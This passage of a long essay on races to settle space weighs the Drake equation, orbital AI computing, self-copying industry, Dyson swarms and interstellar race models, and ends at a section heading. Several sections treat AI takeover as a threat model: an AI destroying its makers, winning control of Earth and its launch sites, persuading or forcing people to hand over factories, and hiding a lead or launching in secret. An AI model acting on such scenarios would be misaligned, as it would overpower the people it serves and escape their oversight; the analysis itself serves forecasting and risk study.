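The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, and the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. Astronomers know these fairly well, and the product of the three is about 0.1. The next three are the chances that life, intelligence and technology appear on such a planet. Optimists put the product of these at about 0.1 too. *L* is the lifetime of a civilisation in years, so *N* is about 0.01 × *L*. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the whole galaxy, which would explain why we have detected no signals from others.

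The silence is weak evidence for the short lifetime, though. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the same formula would give 100 of them among some 250 billion stars, and present telescopes could easily miss them all. Garrett also notes that biologists often assume far lower chances of life and intelligence. If the product of those three terms were one in a million, the galaxy would usually be empty even if civilisations lasted a million years. The lifetime of 100 to 200 years comes from Garrett's premises about AI and spaceflight, so the argument depends on whether those are true.

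### Testing the premises

One objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through the galaxy, and astronomers might see it. Garrett accepts much of this, and thinks a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He also reports that surveys have found no sign of anyone using the energy of whole stars or galaxies, and counts this as further support for a filter.

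But a filter that explains this silence has to stop the AI as well. A nuclear war might do that if the AI still needed people to run its power stations. A superintelligence that killed everyone with a virus would still have the planet's factories, and no one could stop it leaving. If most civilisations ended that way, the galaxy should contain many machines, unless nearly all of them chose to stay at home. Garrett's argument therefore works best for AI that is powerful enough to wreck a civilisation but not to outlive it. A more powerful AI would not prevent expansion and would be the side that starts first.

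The third premise has a different weakness. Garrett himself expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets. How much it helps will depend on how long people have AI that can design habitats and run construction sites but still does what they ask. Twenty years might be enough to establish a settlement, but one year almost certainly would not be.

The fourth premise is that living on several planets would make people safer. Garrett argues that other settlements could survive a disaster on one planet and learn from it, and that people could test AI at remote outposts. This seems right for a virus or a nuclear war. It is less convincing for a superintelligence that wants people gone, because machines can travel to Mars more easily than people can, and a settlement there would probably rely on AI to run its air supply.

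### Where people stand in late 2026

The claim that human settlement is slow still looks right. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but no one has walked on the Moon since 1972, and no one has travelled to Mars.

NASA's Artemis programme aims to put people back on the Moon in 2028. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) describes the mission before the landing, a two-week flight in low Earth orbit planned for the summer of 2027. Four astronauts will practise docking with landers from Blue Origin and SpaceX, which takes three launches. The landing would come on the next mission, Artemis IV. Outside experts doubt the 2028 date, and China hopes to land its own astronauts by 2030. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA will not choose a lander until tests show which is the obvious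 choice.

Even a successful landing would be only an early step toward a settlement that could survive without Earth. Such a settlement would have to make its own food, medicines, computer chips and spare parts. So far, the closest thing to manufacturing on another planet has been a small device on NASA's Perseverance rover. Between 2021 and 2023, it made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air, which is as much as a person uses in about four hours.

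### Where computers stand

Two companies have put data-centre AI chips into orbit. Starcloud, a start-up, launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and trained a small model on it, as Scripps News reports in *Could AI data centers run in space*. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite on 1 October 2026 as the first test of its Project Suncatcher. The satellite carries four of Google's own chips, which together have about the computing power of one server.

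This work is still at an early stage, as the satellite's limits show. Its solar panels supply about one kilowatt. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes. Scripps News gives 15 minutes, after which the chips have to cool down. At the end of October, engineers asked the satellite for a haiku about being in space, and it sent one back as it passed over Svalbard, according to Mediasat's *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (2026). The satellite will fall back and burn up within about six years.

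Everything larger is still a plan. Google intends to launch two linked satellites in 2027 and eventually wants clusters of 81. The biggest plan is SpaceX's Starmind network. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to deploy up to a million data-centre satellites. Only about 17,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit now. According to CNA's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, SpaceX must begin by November 2033, deploy 100,000 by November 2035 and reach 500,000 by November 2038. The article also notes that operators sometimes ask for more satellites than they intend to launch. Amazon's satellite business and other critics have suggested that deploying them all could take centuries.

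*The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the first of these satellites should fly in 2027 and that Elon Musk wants 30 launches a day by 2030. SpaceX's record is 165 launches in a year. The plan relies on Starship, a very large reusable rocket that is still in development. On a recent flight, the launch tower caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms, but the booster had exploded the day before, according to the L.A. Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

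Cost, heat and a shortage of rockets could delay all of these projects. Google thinks AI clusters in space could become feasible around 2035 if launches cost about $200 per kilogram. Launches now cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*. Google's researchers estimate that Starship would have to fly 1,800 times before experience cut costs as it did for SpaceX's earlier rockets. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, writes that one megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator. A gigawatt, the size of a large data-centre campus on Earth, would need more than a square kilometre. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, describes booking launches as the hard part for Starcloud, because SpaceX plans to retire its Falcon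 9 in 2028.

All of this hardware depends on Earth. People build the chips, launch them, send them work and use the results. If the launches stopped, the satellites would fail one by one and nothing in orbit could replace them. An AI that took control of a million such satellites would have a great deal of computing power, but it could not make new chips without factories on the ground. A lunar base full of people would have the same weakness. Neither biological nor digital minds can expand independently until they have working replicators.

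### What doubling does

Suppose Musk gets his 30 launches a day and each carries 100 tonnes. SpaceX would then put about a billion kilograms into orbit every year. Launching as much material as there is in the planet Mercury would take 300 trillion years at that rate. Industry that copies itself grows very differently, because each new factory builds further factories. The number of doublings needed to grow from a mass *m* to a mass *M* is

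$$n = \log_2 \frac{M}{m}$$

Growing from a billion kilograms to the mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, takes about 48 doublings. The total time depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

| What doubles | Time to double | Time for 46 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast industry | 1 month | 4 years |
| Fast industry | 1 year | 46 years |
| One of the fastest-growing human groups on record | 17 years | 780 years |
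| World population in the 1960s | 33 years | 1,500 years |
| Freitas's seed | 53.7 years | 2,500 years |

The starting size matters much less. Freitas's seed is over 2,000 times lighter than a billion kilograms, but starting from it adds only 11 doublings, which would take less than a year at one a month.

Nearly all of the growth also comes at the end. Seven doublings before the finish, the industry has less than 1 per cent of its final mass. With a doubling time of one month, Mercury would look almost untouched seven months before it was gone, so a rival who waited for visible proof would wait until very late.

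Humans cannot reproduce this fast. The fast-growing group in the table is the Hutterites, farming communities in North America who had about ten children per family and grew by roughly 4 per cent a year in the decades before 1950. Artificial wombs could allow a larger increase in one generation, but they would not make children grow up faster. Digital minds can copy themselves as fast as their industry makes computers, so their population could double every month if their factories did.

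Humans need not fall behind in wealth or energy. A family that owns a set of replicators gets richer as fast as an AI that owns an identical set, even without having more children. But the family cannot match the AI in number of minds. If industry doubled every eight months for 31 years while the human population doubled every 17 years, each person would own tens of trillions of times more machinery than at the start, and could inspect almost none of it. Humans would keep pace only as long as the machines, and whatever AI ran them, kept working on their behalf.

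### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a schedule for turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, where it becomes solar collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury and allow more mining. They make the following assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector ends up as useful energy at Mercury.
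- A tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram at the start. The rest goes into processing the material or is wasted.
- Making the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, the machines would finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. Processing the final load would take another five years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

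The five years are a delay, not a doubling time. With these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in a year for about another 130 square kilometres. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so finishing in 36 years means doubling every eight months on average, about 80 times as fast as Freitas's seed.

Heat is one reason to doubt the schedule. Dismantling Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules just to overcome its gravity. Suppose half of that lifting happens in the last four years, and only a tenth of the energy used goes into lifting while the rest becomes heat at the planet. Every square metre of the surface would have to shed about 860 megawatts, and the ground would be roughly twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Builders could avoid some of this by processing the ore in orbit, or by mining many small asteroids, which cool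 more easily. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core but argue that the details matter little, since any process that feeds on its own output finishes after a small number of cycles. That is true of the middle of the growth, but heat limits the last few years, when most of the work happens.

A shortage of one rare material needed for computers or engines could also slow the growth. The calculation assumes full automation, with no delays from waiting for human workers.

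### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

One writer on space governance uses this kind of growth to divide the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone may gain control of Earth, probably through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If no one does, the contest moves to the Sun, where someone may gain control by building a Dyson swarm. If no one gains control there either, the contest moves to the rest of the galaxy. The writer guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the outcome, the second about 30 per cent, and the third almost nothing.

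The second stage comes before the third because fast ships need a lot of energy. A group that left for another star straight away would have to fly slowly on rockets or rely on a laser back home, which a rival could block. If it stayed and built even part of a swarm first, it could launch faster ships later. At the efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a thousandth of a full swarm would supply more than six billion times as much energy as humanity uses now.

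The writer thinks a small lead could decide this stage. After four years of growth, the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area, and after five years about 150 times. A rival who started four years late would need about 80 times the initial investment to match it. If the first mover had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, and might not be able to build and launch that much hardware in time. The first mover might also hide its lead for a while by posing as an asteroid-mining company, though the writer gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working.

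The writer's estimate that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years deserves caution because it is based mostly on an unpublished model that no one else can check. The model reworks Armstrong and Sandberg's to account for refining and to try asteroids in place of Mercury. The 80-fold figure may come from the same work, but it does fit Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, since growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months.

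The penalty for starting late depends on the doubling time. A rival that starts *t* years late, with machines that double every *T* years, has to begin with 2^(*t*/*T*) times as much machinery as the first mover did. For a four-year delay, that means starting 16 times bigger if the machines double every year, but only 5 per cent bigger with Freitas's seed. If industry doubled every month, the first mover could have finished dismantling Mercury before the rival began.

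A late starter with better machines could still win. If the leader's swarm doubles every eight months and a rival that starts four years later doubles its own every six, the rival catches up in year 16, long before the swarm is complete. Technology would probably be improving quickly then, so the first to start might not have the best design.

Two or more owners could also end up sharing the Sun, but they might compete for its light. Each could put collectors closer to the Sun than the others' to catch the light first, which might push them all inward until their equipment overheated.

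Critics of the three-stage account have raised a more basic objection. If a one-year delay is such a large disadvantage, everyone with the right technology will know it, and no one will wait a year. Rivals would start almost together, and going first would bring little advantage. The writer replies that one side might already own mines and factories in space, or might make a huge investment that others thought too risky, while its rivals were busy competing on Earth. This seems possible, but it requires every rival to overlook the value of moving early.

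Another reply is that growth on Earth may settle the contest before anyone builds much in space, because a leader that pulled far enough ahead could stop others from launching. The sums partly support this. Sunlight reaching Earth carries about 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, which leaves room for 13 more doublings. The Sun's whole output would allow about 44. At eight months each, the first 13 would take about nine years. Someone who won control of Earth in that time would control all the launch sites. If no one did, the remaining 31 doublings could only happen in space. The writer concedes that intelligence might matter more than energy, and that a superintelligence on Earth could defeat someone who owned a Dyson swarm but had weaker AI.

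Most of the technology needed to start expanding through the Solar System does not exist, and the people who work on asteroid mining, space manufacturing and power beaming do so in separate, poorly funded projects. Bringing these together quickly would take an effort larger than Apollo, and an effort that large would be very hard to hide. For now, it would also need factories, rockets and launch licences on Earth, all of which humans control. An AI that wanted to start first would have to persuade people to give it these, take them by force, or already be running them.

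## Crossing the galaxy, overtaking and claiming first

Inside the Solar System, who gets ahead depends largely on how quickly each side's industry doubles. Doubling time matters much less between the stars, where the limits of space soon end exponential growth. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, a species that doubled its number of worlds every 100,000 years would, after 10 million years, need a hundred million times as many stars as the visible universe contains. Once the nearby stars are taken, the lead depends on how fast each side's frontier advances.

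### From one hop to the whole galaxy

With ships at speed *v*, hops of length *d* and a settlement time of *s*, as in the formula for front speed, crossing a distance *D* takes

$$T = \frac{D}{v} + \frac{D}{d}\,s$$

The first term is the total travel time, and the second is the total time spent at stops. The table applies this formula to a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, crossed in 10,000 hops of 10 light years.

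| Settlement time | Front speed with ships at 0.1c | Crossing time at 0.1c | Crossing time at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.091c | 1.1 million years | 0.3 million years |
| 500 years | 0.017c | 6 million years | 5.2 million years |
| 5,000 years | 0.002c | 51 million years | 50 million years |

Each hop at 0.1c takes 100 years. If colonies need only 10 years before sending out new ships, flying five times as fast makes the crossing nearly four times as fast. If they need 5,000 years, the faster ships shorten the crossing by less than 2 per cent, while halving the settlement time would shorten it by 25 million years. Digital minds therefore gain little from their faster ships unless they also build quickly. With the 1,000 years that Freitas allowed between generations of probes, going from 0.1c to 0.5c shortens the crossing only from 11 million years to 10.2 million.

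Slow builders can make up for some of this by flying further each time. With hops of 100 light years at 0.1c and 5,000 years at each stop, the crossing takes 6 million years instead of 51 million. But the ships have to last 1,000 years in flight, and most stars behind the front stay empty.

Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, considers settlers who go only to stars with habitable planets, which he puts at no more than one star in a hundred, about 31 light years apart. At 0.15c, each flight takes 206 years. If each colony then needs 103 years to prepare the next mission, settlement starting near the galaxy's centre spreads at 0.1c and reaches the whole galaxy in about 400,000 years. With 2,900 years of preparation it takes 4 million years, and with 31,000 years it takes 40 million. These settlers would leave 99 stars out of 100 unused. Digital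 minds, which don't need habitable planets, could occupy the rest long afterwards, so the first to cross the galaxy would not necessarily own most of it.

Hart's estimate of 650,000 years is at the fast end. At 0.1c, a ship covers 65,000 light years in that time only if it never stops. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives his upper limit as 2 million years, which would allow a stop of about 200 years every 10 light years over the same distance.

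The formula stops working for very slow ships. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) assume ships no faster than present probes, about 0.0001c, with a range of about 33 light years. They also assume that each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years and that technology never improves. If stars stood still, hops of 10 light years would take 100,000 years each, and the crossing would take over a billion years.

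But stars drift past one another at about the same speed as these ships. During one flight, new stars come within range of every colony, and the colonies spread around the galaxy. Wright and colleagues compare this to the mixing of a gas and conclude that settlers would fill the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years, even with ships this slow. Ships could go faster by swinging past stars of the galactic halo, which move about ten times as fast relative to the disc. For ships faster than roughly 0.01c, the drift hardly matters and the simple formula is good enough.

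### Expansion that stalls

All of these estimates assume that the colonies keep sending ships. Prantzos calculates that each colony has to launch only 1.1 or 1.2 ships on average to keep his expansion front moving. That leaves little margin, because the expansion would die out if the average colony founded fewer than one new colony.

In Geoffrey Landis's model of galactic settlement, some colonies never send ships, and they can hem in the ones that do, leaving empty regions thousands of light years across. William Newman and Carl Sagan found that a civilisation whose population did not grow might need 10 billion years to fill the galaxy, about the galaxy's age. Jeremiah Ostriker and Edwin Turner argued that several expanding civilisations would slow one another down.

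Wright and colleagues have two good replies. The stars' own motion would carry settlers into the empty regions within about one rotation of the galaxy. Colonies also need not be crowded to launch ships, just as Europe was not full when Europeans crossed the Atlantic. One ship every 10,000 years, sent for any reason, is enough. Colonies many light years apart also cannot easily enforce a common decision to stop.

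These replies show that stalling is unlikely to last for billions of years, but they do not rule out a stall of a million years, which is a long time in a race. A human colony might lose interest in expanding after a few generations, whereas designers could program replicators to continue. However, replicators that carry minds able to change their plans may lose interest too.

### Overtaking

Suppose that settlers leave Earth at 0.1c and a rival sets out in the same direction 100 years later at 0.5c. The settlers are then 10 light years away. The rival gains 0.4 light years on them every year, and passes them 25 years after its own departure, 125 years after theirs, at a distance of 12.5 light years. In general, a head start of *t* years protects the slower side out to a distance

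$$x = \frac{t}{1/v_1 - 1/v_2}$$

where *v*₁ is the slower speed and *v*₂ the faster one, both as fractions of *c*.

The settlers would be first to reach the stars within 12.5 light years, about 25 of the 100 nearest. The rival would claim every star beyond that. The settlers would need a head start of 800 years to stay ahead for 100 light years, and 800,000 years to stay ahead across the whole galaxy.

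The uncertainty about a digital traveller's weight makes little difference to how far a crewed ship can stay ahead. At the speeds worked out earlier for a launch mass of 20,000 tonnes, a crewed ship that leaves 100 years before a replicator keeps its lead for about 14 light years if the replicator weighs 30 grams, and 20 if it weighs 500 tonnes.

When ships stop to settle along the way, the outcome depends on how fast each side's frontier advances, including the stops, and the slower side usually does worse than in a nonstop race. Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart along a line, and the settlers need 500 years at each star before launching another ship, while the rival needs 50. The settlers reach the first star in year 100, just as the rival leaves Earth. The rival flies past them, reaches the second star in year 140, and then advances one star every 70 years. By year 600, when the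 settlers can send their next ship, the rival has reached the star 80 light years from Earth, so the settlers get only the first star.

### When to wait for a faster ship

The faster ship could come from the voyagers' own side rather than from a rival. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew spends 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled it. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this the incentive trap. Voyagers who expect a later ship to overtake them have a reason to stay at home, so the voyage may never begin.

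Kennedy showed that there is a best time to leave. If a trip would take τ₀ years with today's ships and speeds double every *h* years, then someone who waits *t* years arrives after

$$t + \tau_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

years in total. Waiting pays as long as each year of delay shortens the flight by more than a year. That stops being true when the flight takes *h*/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. As Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, puts it, a departure at that moment beats a departure at any other, earlier or later.

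The best time to leave depends heavily on how fast speeds improve. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own example of a star 6 light years away and growth of 1.4 per cent a year, for which the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and fly for 145. The rule gives a 145-year flight if speeds double once a century.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, finds much faster growth in historical top speeds. A steam locomotive of 1804 moved at about one metre per second, and Voyager 1 was leaving the Solar System at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Speed doubled 14 times in those 211 years, or once every 15 years. At this rate, travellers facing a 100-year journey today would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years, when the trip would take 22, and travellers to Alpha Centauri should leave once their ships reach about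 0.2c. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue. The trend also combines trains, aircraft and space probes, which have little in common, and speed records tend to jump when a new technology arrives.

Under this rule, if two groups' ships improve at the same rate but one group's are always *k* times slower, that group's earliest possible arrival is (*h*/ln 2) × ln *k* years later, whatever the distance. With Heller's doubling time for *h*, a group whose ships are five times slower would arrive about 35 years later, because it waits until its own ships are fast enough. This holds only while both groups travel far below the speed of light, but it suggests that the weight of human passengers might delay their arrival at nearby stars by decades rather than centuries.

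The speed of light limits how much time a civilization can save by waiting for a faster ship. A ship at 0.5c reaches Proxima in 8.4 years and light takes 4.2, so waiting more than 4.2 years cannot lead to an earlier arrival. Much longer waits can make sense for distant targets. *Space races* notes that over a billion light years, an improvement in speed of one billionth of *c* is worth a year's delay.

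Kennedy doubts that a "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, would remove the trap, though it would at least shorten it. If ships improved enormously every year, travellers would wait only until further improvements were too small to matter.

Kennedy also suggests how to persuade people to leave before or after the best moment. According to Centauri Dreams, he would tell them that others will either be there to welcome them or arrive soon afterwards with newer technology, which is reassuring if the others are friendly.

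### Sandberg's race

Sandberg asks what happens when two groups start from the same place and each wants as much of the universe as possible. He assumes technology has reached its limits, so both sides can automate anything seen in nature and turn matter entirely into energy. He also assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that both sides can aim accurately at distant galaxies, and that nobody can profitably take a place someone else has claimed.

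Each group has a mass *R* of material, from which it builds *N* probes of mass *m*. It turns the rest into energy to launch them. Since a moving probe has a total energy of γ*mc*², where γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), the most it can achieve is

$$\gamma = \frac{R}{Nm}$$

The more of its material a group turns into probes, the slower they fly. If half the material becomes probes, γ is 2 and they fly at 0.87c. If a quarter does, γ is 4 and they fly at 0.97c.

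Under these rules, the group with more material wins everything if both groups can see each other's plans. It sends the same number of probes to the same places and uses its extra material to make them faster. Suppose both groups aim for 100 stars 200 light years away, and the richer group has twice as much material. If the poorer group uses half of its material for probes, it arrives after 231 years, while the richer group sends just as many probes and arrives after 207 years.

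The poorer group could give up on 90 of the stars and put all its energy into reaching the other ten. Its ten probes would then travel at a γ of 20 and take just over 200 years. If the richer group knows which ten stars they are heading for, it can beat them there with slightly more than half of its material and send probes to the other 90 stars, uncontested, at about 0.89c. If it doesn't know, it spreads its effort evenly and loses the ten, so the poorer group gains a lot by hiding or randomising its targets.

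Sandberg gives both groups identical probes, but the formula also covers unequal ones. A payload ten times as heavy has the same effect as having a tenth of the material. People sending 5,000-tonne crewed ships would need ten times their rival's resources to match 500-tonne replicators, and about 170 million times to match 30-gram replicators. They could avoid this handicap by sending machines or embryos first.

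#### Starting early and in secret

Groups whose technology is still improving have a reason to wait, as in Kennedy's calculation. The richer group should launch early only if it expects further progress to add less speed than its extra resources already give it. If both groups reason this way, they wait until their technology is mature, and then the richer group wins. Sandberg points out that the weaker group may therefore prefer to launch early and secretly.

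Leaving in secret helps a side most when its ships are already nearly as fast as any that might later follow. Suppose the weaker side leaves at 0.3c, and its rival notices 30 years later and follows at 0.9c. The weaker side would reach first only the stars within 13.5 light years, a few dozen at most. If its ships had flown at 0.85c, the same head start would let it reach first everything within about 460 light years, which is over a million stars.

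Spacecraft probably have a highest useful speed, because the thin hydrogen between the stars heats them as they fly through it. At 0.87c, the front of a ship receives about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. Dust grains also limit speed, though a heavier, better shielded probe can raise that limit. Once both sides fly at the highest useful speed, neither can overtake the other, even if one left only a day earlier.

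More resources then only give a group more chances. A group might launch many unreliable probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, hoping that one gets through where its rival's fails. The richer group can still claim the safe targets and leave its rival the riskier ones.

The side that sends digital minds would find it easier to keep its launches secret. Small probes need much less energy than a crewed ship, so a few launches from the outer Solar System might pass unnoticed, while a crewed launch at the same speed would be hard to miss.

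#### Near first, then far

A weaker group can also collect more resources before the long flight. In Sandberg's example, one group starts with 80 per cent of a solar system's material and heads straight for a target 200 light years away, flying at 0.83c and arriving after 240 years. The other group has the remaining 20 per cent, and flying straight there at 0.55c would take it 361 years. Instead it sends ships to the nearest stars, turns what it finds there into energy, and then launches much faster probes. It arrives after 214 years.

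If the second group gathers resources for less than 7 years, it does not collect enough to catch up, and if it gathers them for more than 40, the first group is too far ahead. The best time is around a dozen years. By then, ships travelling at 0.55c could have reached only Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star, so the example requires the group to turn whole stars into fuel almost as soon as it arrives.

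Sandberg recognises that slow building would spoil the plan, and mentions an earlier estimate that putting new resources to use takes about 40 years. Adding that delay to his example pushes the arrival to about year 254, and the first group wins after all. Gathering nearby resources first would be faster again for targets beyond roughly 280 light years. Over distances like the width of the galaxy, 40 years is trivial and the strategy is clearly right.

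Both groups should claim the nearby stars first. The first group could have reached them before its rival, and it lost only because it ignored them. If it had claimed them before launching for the distant stars, it would have kept its lead. The race for the distant stars therefore depends on who claims the nearby ones, and a short settlement time gives a side an advantage there that faster ships alone would not.

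A race also changes how a civilisation should divide its energy among its probes. Without a rival, it fills a region fastest if all its probes arrive at the same time, so it should send probes slowly to nearby targets and save energy for the distant ones, but a rival can easily overtake those slow probes.

Sandberg does not expect racing to waste much of the resources at stake, because speed is limited and the fuel needed to approach that limit is very small compared with the resources within reach. The exceptions are long, dusty routes that need huge numbers of spare probes, and races at the speed limit in which groups spend resources on a chance of winning. He is more worried that groups will be unable to coordinate once they are far apart, so that bad rules, or none, could lead to enormous losses later.

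### What waiting costs

A civilisation with no rival has little reason to hurry. No star in the Milky Way will move out of reach, because gravity holds the galaxy and its neighbours together. But the universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything that leaves now, even light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part still within reach the affectable universe, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals sent from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, a few per cent of those in the observable universe.

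Every year, galaxies leave the region we could ever reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, or four galaxies out of 20 billion. Other estimates are closer to one galaxy a year. Ord argues that the fraction lost is what matters, and that it is tiny, though he grants that the loss might seem to call for "a desperate rush". A delay of 1,000 years would lose one part in five million, so it would be worth accepting if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than that.

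Stars also burn fuel while nobody uses their light. A star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years, so a year's delay wastes roughly one part in 10 billion of its output. The absolute loss is very large to someone who cares about all the lives this energy could have supported, but the fraction lost is about as small as the fraction of galaxies lost.

Slower ships could reach far fewer galaxies. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5c, with no further push, could reach galaxies that are now up to about 4 billion light years away. If it stopped every billion years to refuel and launch again, it could reach 7.5 billion, and the limit at the speed of light is about 15 billion. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the first probe could reach under 2 per cent of the affectable galaxies and the second about 12 per cent. At 0.1c the share would be about a tenth of one per cent,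 even with constant refuelling. A civilisation that never improved its ships would therefore lose nearly everything beyond its own neighbourhood, even without a competitor. But it could take a million years to improve them and lose only 0.02 per cent of the affectable universe.

A calculation by David Kipping, described in Centauri Dreams, suggests that alien expansion must be extremely rare. If one galaxy in 240,000 had started a wave of replicators spreading at 0.1c, half the universe would be full by now. Not seeing any replicators is weaker evidence of this rarity than it looks, because we could not have evolved in a place they had already transformed. Still, any expanding aliens are probably so far away that humanity would at least reach the stars around it first.

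A rival from Earth would leave no such protected region. Both sides would start from the same place, so the faster side would arrive first everywhere except where the slower side's head start was enough to get it there sooner. If humans waited 1,000 years while AIs expanded with a front speed of 0.1c, the AIs would already hold the roughly 17,000 stars within 100 light years. Humans would lose almost nothing by waiting a million years if they were alone, but in that time the AIs could cross the whole galaxy.

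How bad this would be also depends on what each side wants the stars for. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* cites research finding that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If that held for stars, going from one star to 10²¹ would be 21 equal steps. A civilisation that lost 99 per cent of the stars within reach would lose two of those steps, and one confined to the Solar System would lose all 21. An AI might not value resources this way, and some humans might not either. But a side that did would care much more about being sure of some share than about getting the largest one.

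## Whether an AI with access to space would leave Earth alone

Eight billion people could live on a minute part of the Sun's output, and an AI that could leave Earth would have the rest of the Solar System and the galaxy available to it. Some writers conclude that it would have no quarrel with the people who stayed behind. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nearly all the matter and energy within reach lies off Earth.
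2. AI can get to it soon and cheaply.
3. Humans cannot compete for it.
4. Taking Earth would therefore gain AI very little, so it has no reason to fight.

Tipler holds roughly this view and adds that AIs will be peaceful by upbringing, because they will start life as individuals with a scientific outlook and no tribe. He compares Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated, and writes that almost everyone left and nobody wants to go back. But the comparison undermines his argument, because millions of people live in the Rift Valley today, and in the late nineteenth century Europeans, whose distant ancestors had left Africa, returned with guns and ruled it even though they already had plenty of land elsewhere.

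Schmidhuber's keynote, as TelecomTV reports it, contains the first and third premises. He expects AIs to notice that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere", and to expand in a way humans cannot follow.

Bardi gives the most detailed version of this argument, based on the treeline on a mountain. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain height the cold stops them from moving nutrients properly, and grass grows without competition from them. Bardi expects a similar line between AIs and humans. Solar panels work poorly in wet tropical forests, in monsoon belts and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude, and he estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. In orbit, a panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, while the best sites on Earth average about 200 after losses. The Moon, Mars and the asteroids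 have minerals that are easier to lift into space than Earth's. AIs might also have a reason to keep Earth's climate stable if they want living cells to make some organic compounds.

The comparison is weak because trees cannot live above the treeline, whereas solar panels still work in Norway, though they produce less power. Bardi accepts this and argues that a shortage of minerals would keep AIs in the sunniest places. That shortage would ease as they mined more of the Solar System, but they might cover more of Earth first.

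He also points to chimpanzees, which survived alongside humans because people did not want to live in trees. But living elsewhere has not stopped people from clearing chimpanzees' forests for timber and farmland, which is partly why chimpanzees are endangered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a similar example in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that humans live on the surface but still dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal.

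### How much lies off Earth, and how soon

The first premise is true of sunlight but much less true of rock, because Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets and some 2,500 times as much as the entire asteroid belt. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes 63 million joules, compared with 9 million on Mercury and under 3 million on the Moon, so a builder in a hurry would mine elsewhere first. But Earth's strong gravity might only postpone the mining, since a finished Dyson swarm with the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed for Mercury could supply enough energy to take the whole Earth apart in about seven months.

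The second premise, that AI can reach space soon and cheaply, is also open to doubt. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the common claim that Dyson swarms and near-light-speed ships will follow within a few years of automated AI research, and calls for more thought about what building a Dyson sphere would take. If an AI needs decades to become independent of Earth, the case for peace is weaker, because the AI will compete for Earth's land, metals and power in the meantime. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that Earth probably has enough energy to run the computers that would work out how to use the Sun. Early growth would then happen on Earth, even if nearly all later growth happened in space.

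The third premise holds for crewed ships, but it fails if humans send machines that stay loyal to them or build a second AI to compete on their behalf. In either case, the first AI would gain something by stopping the humans.

Moravec described another way that machines in space could threaten Earth. In a prediction that Elon University has collected, companies run robot factories in space with no one nearby. One company goes out of business, and its abandoned research division becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that turns everything around it into more machines. The people living in comfortable retirement on Earth then have a big problem, even though the machines already have all of space around them.

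### An AI that can have both

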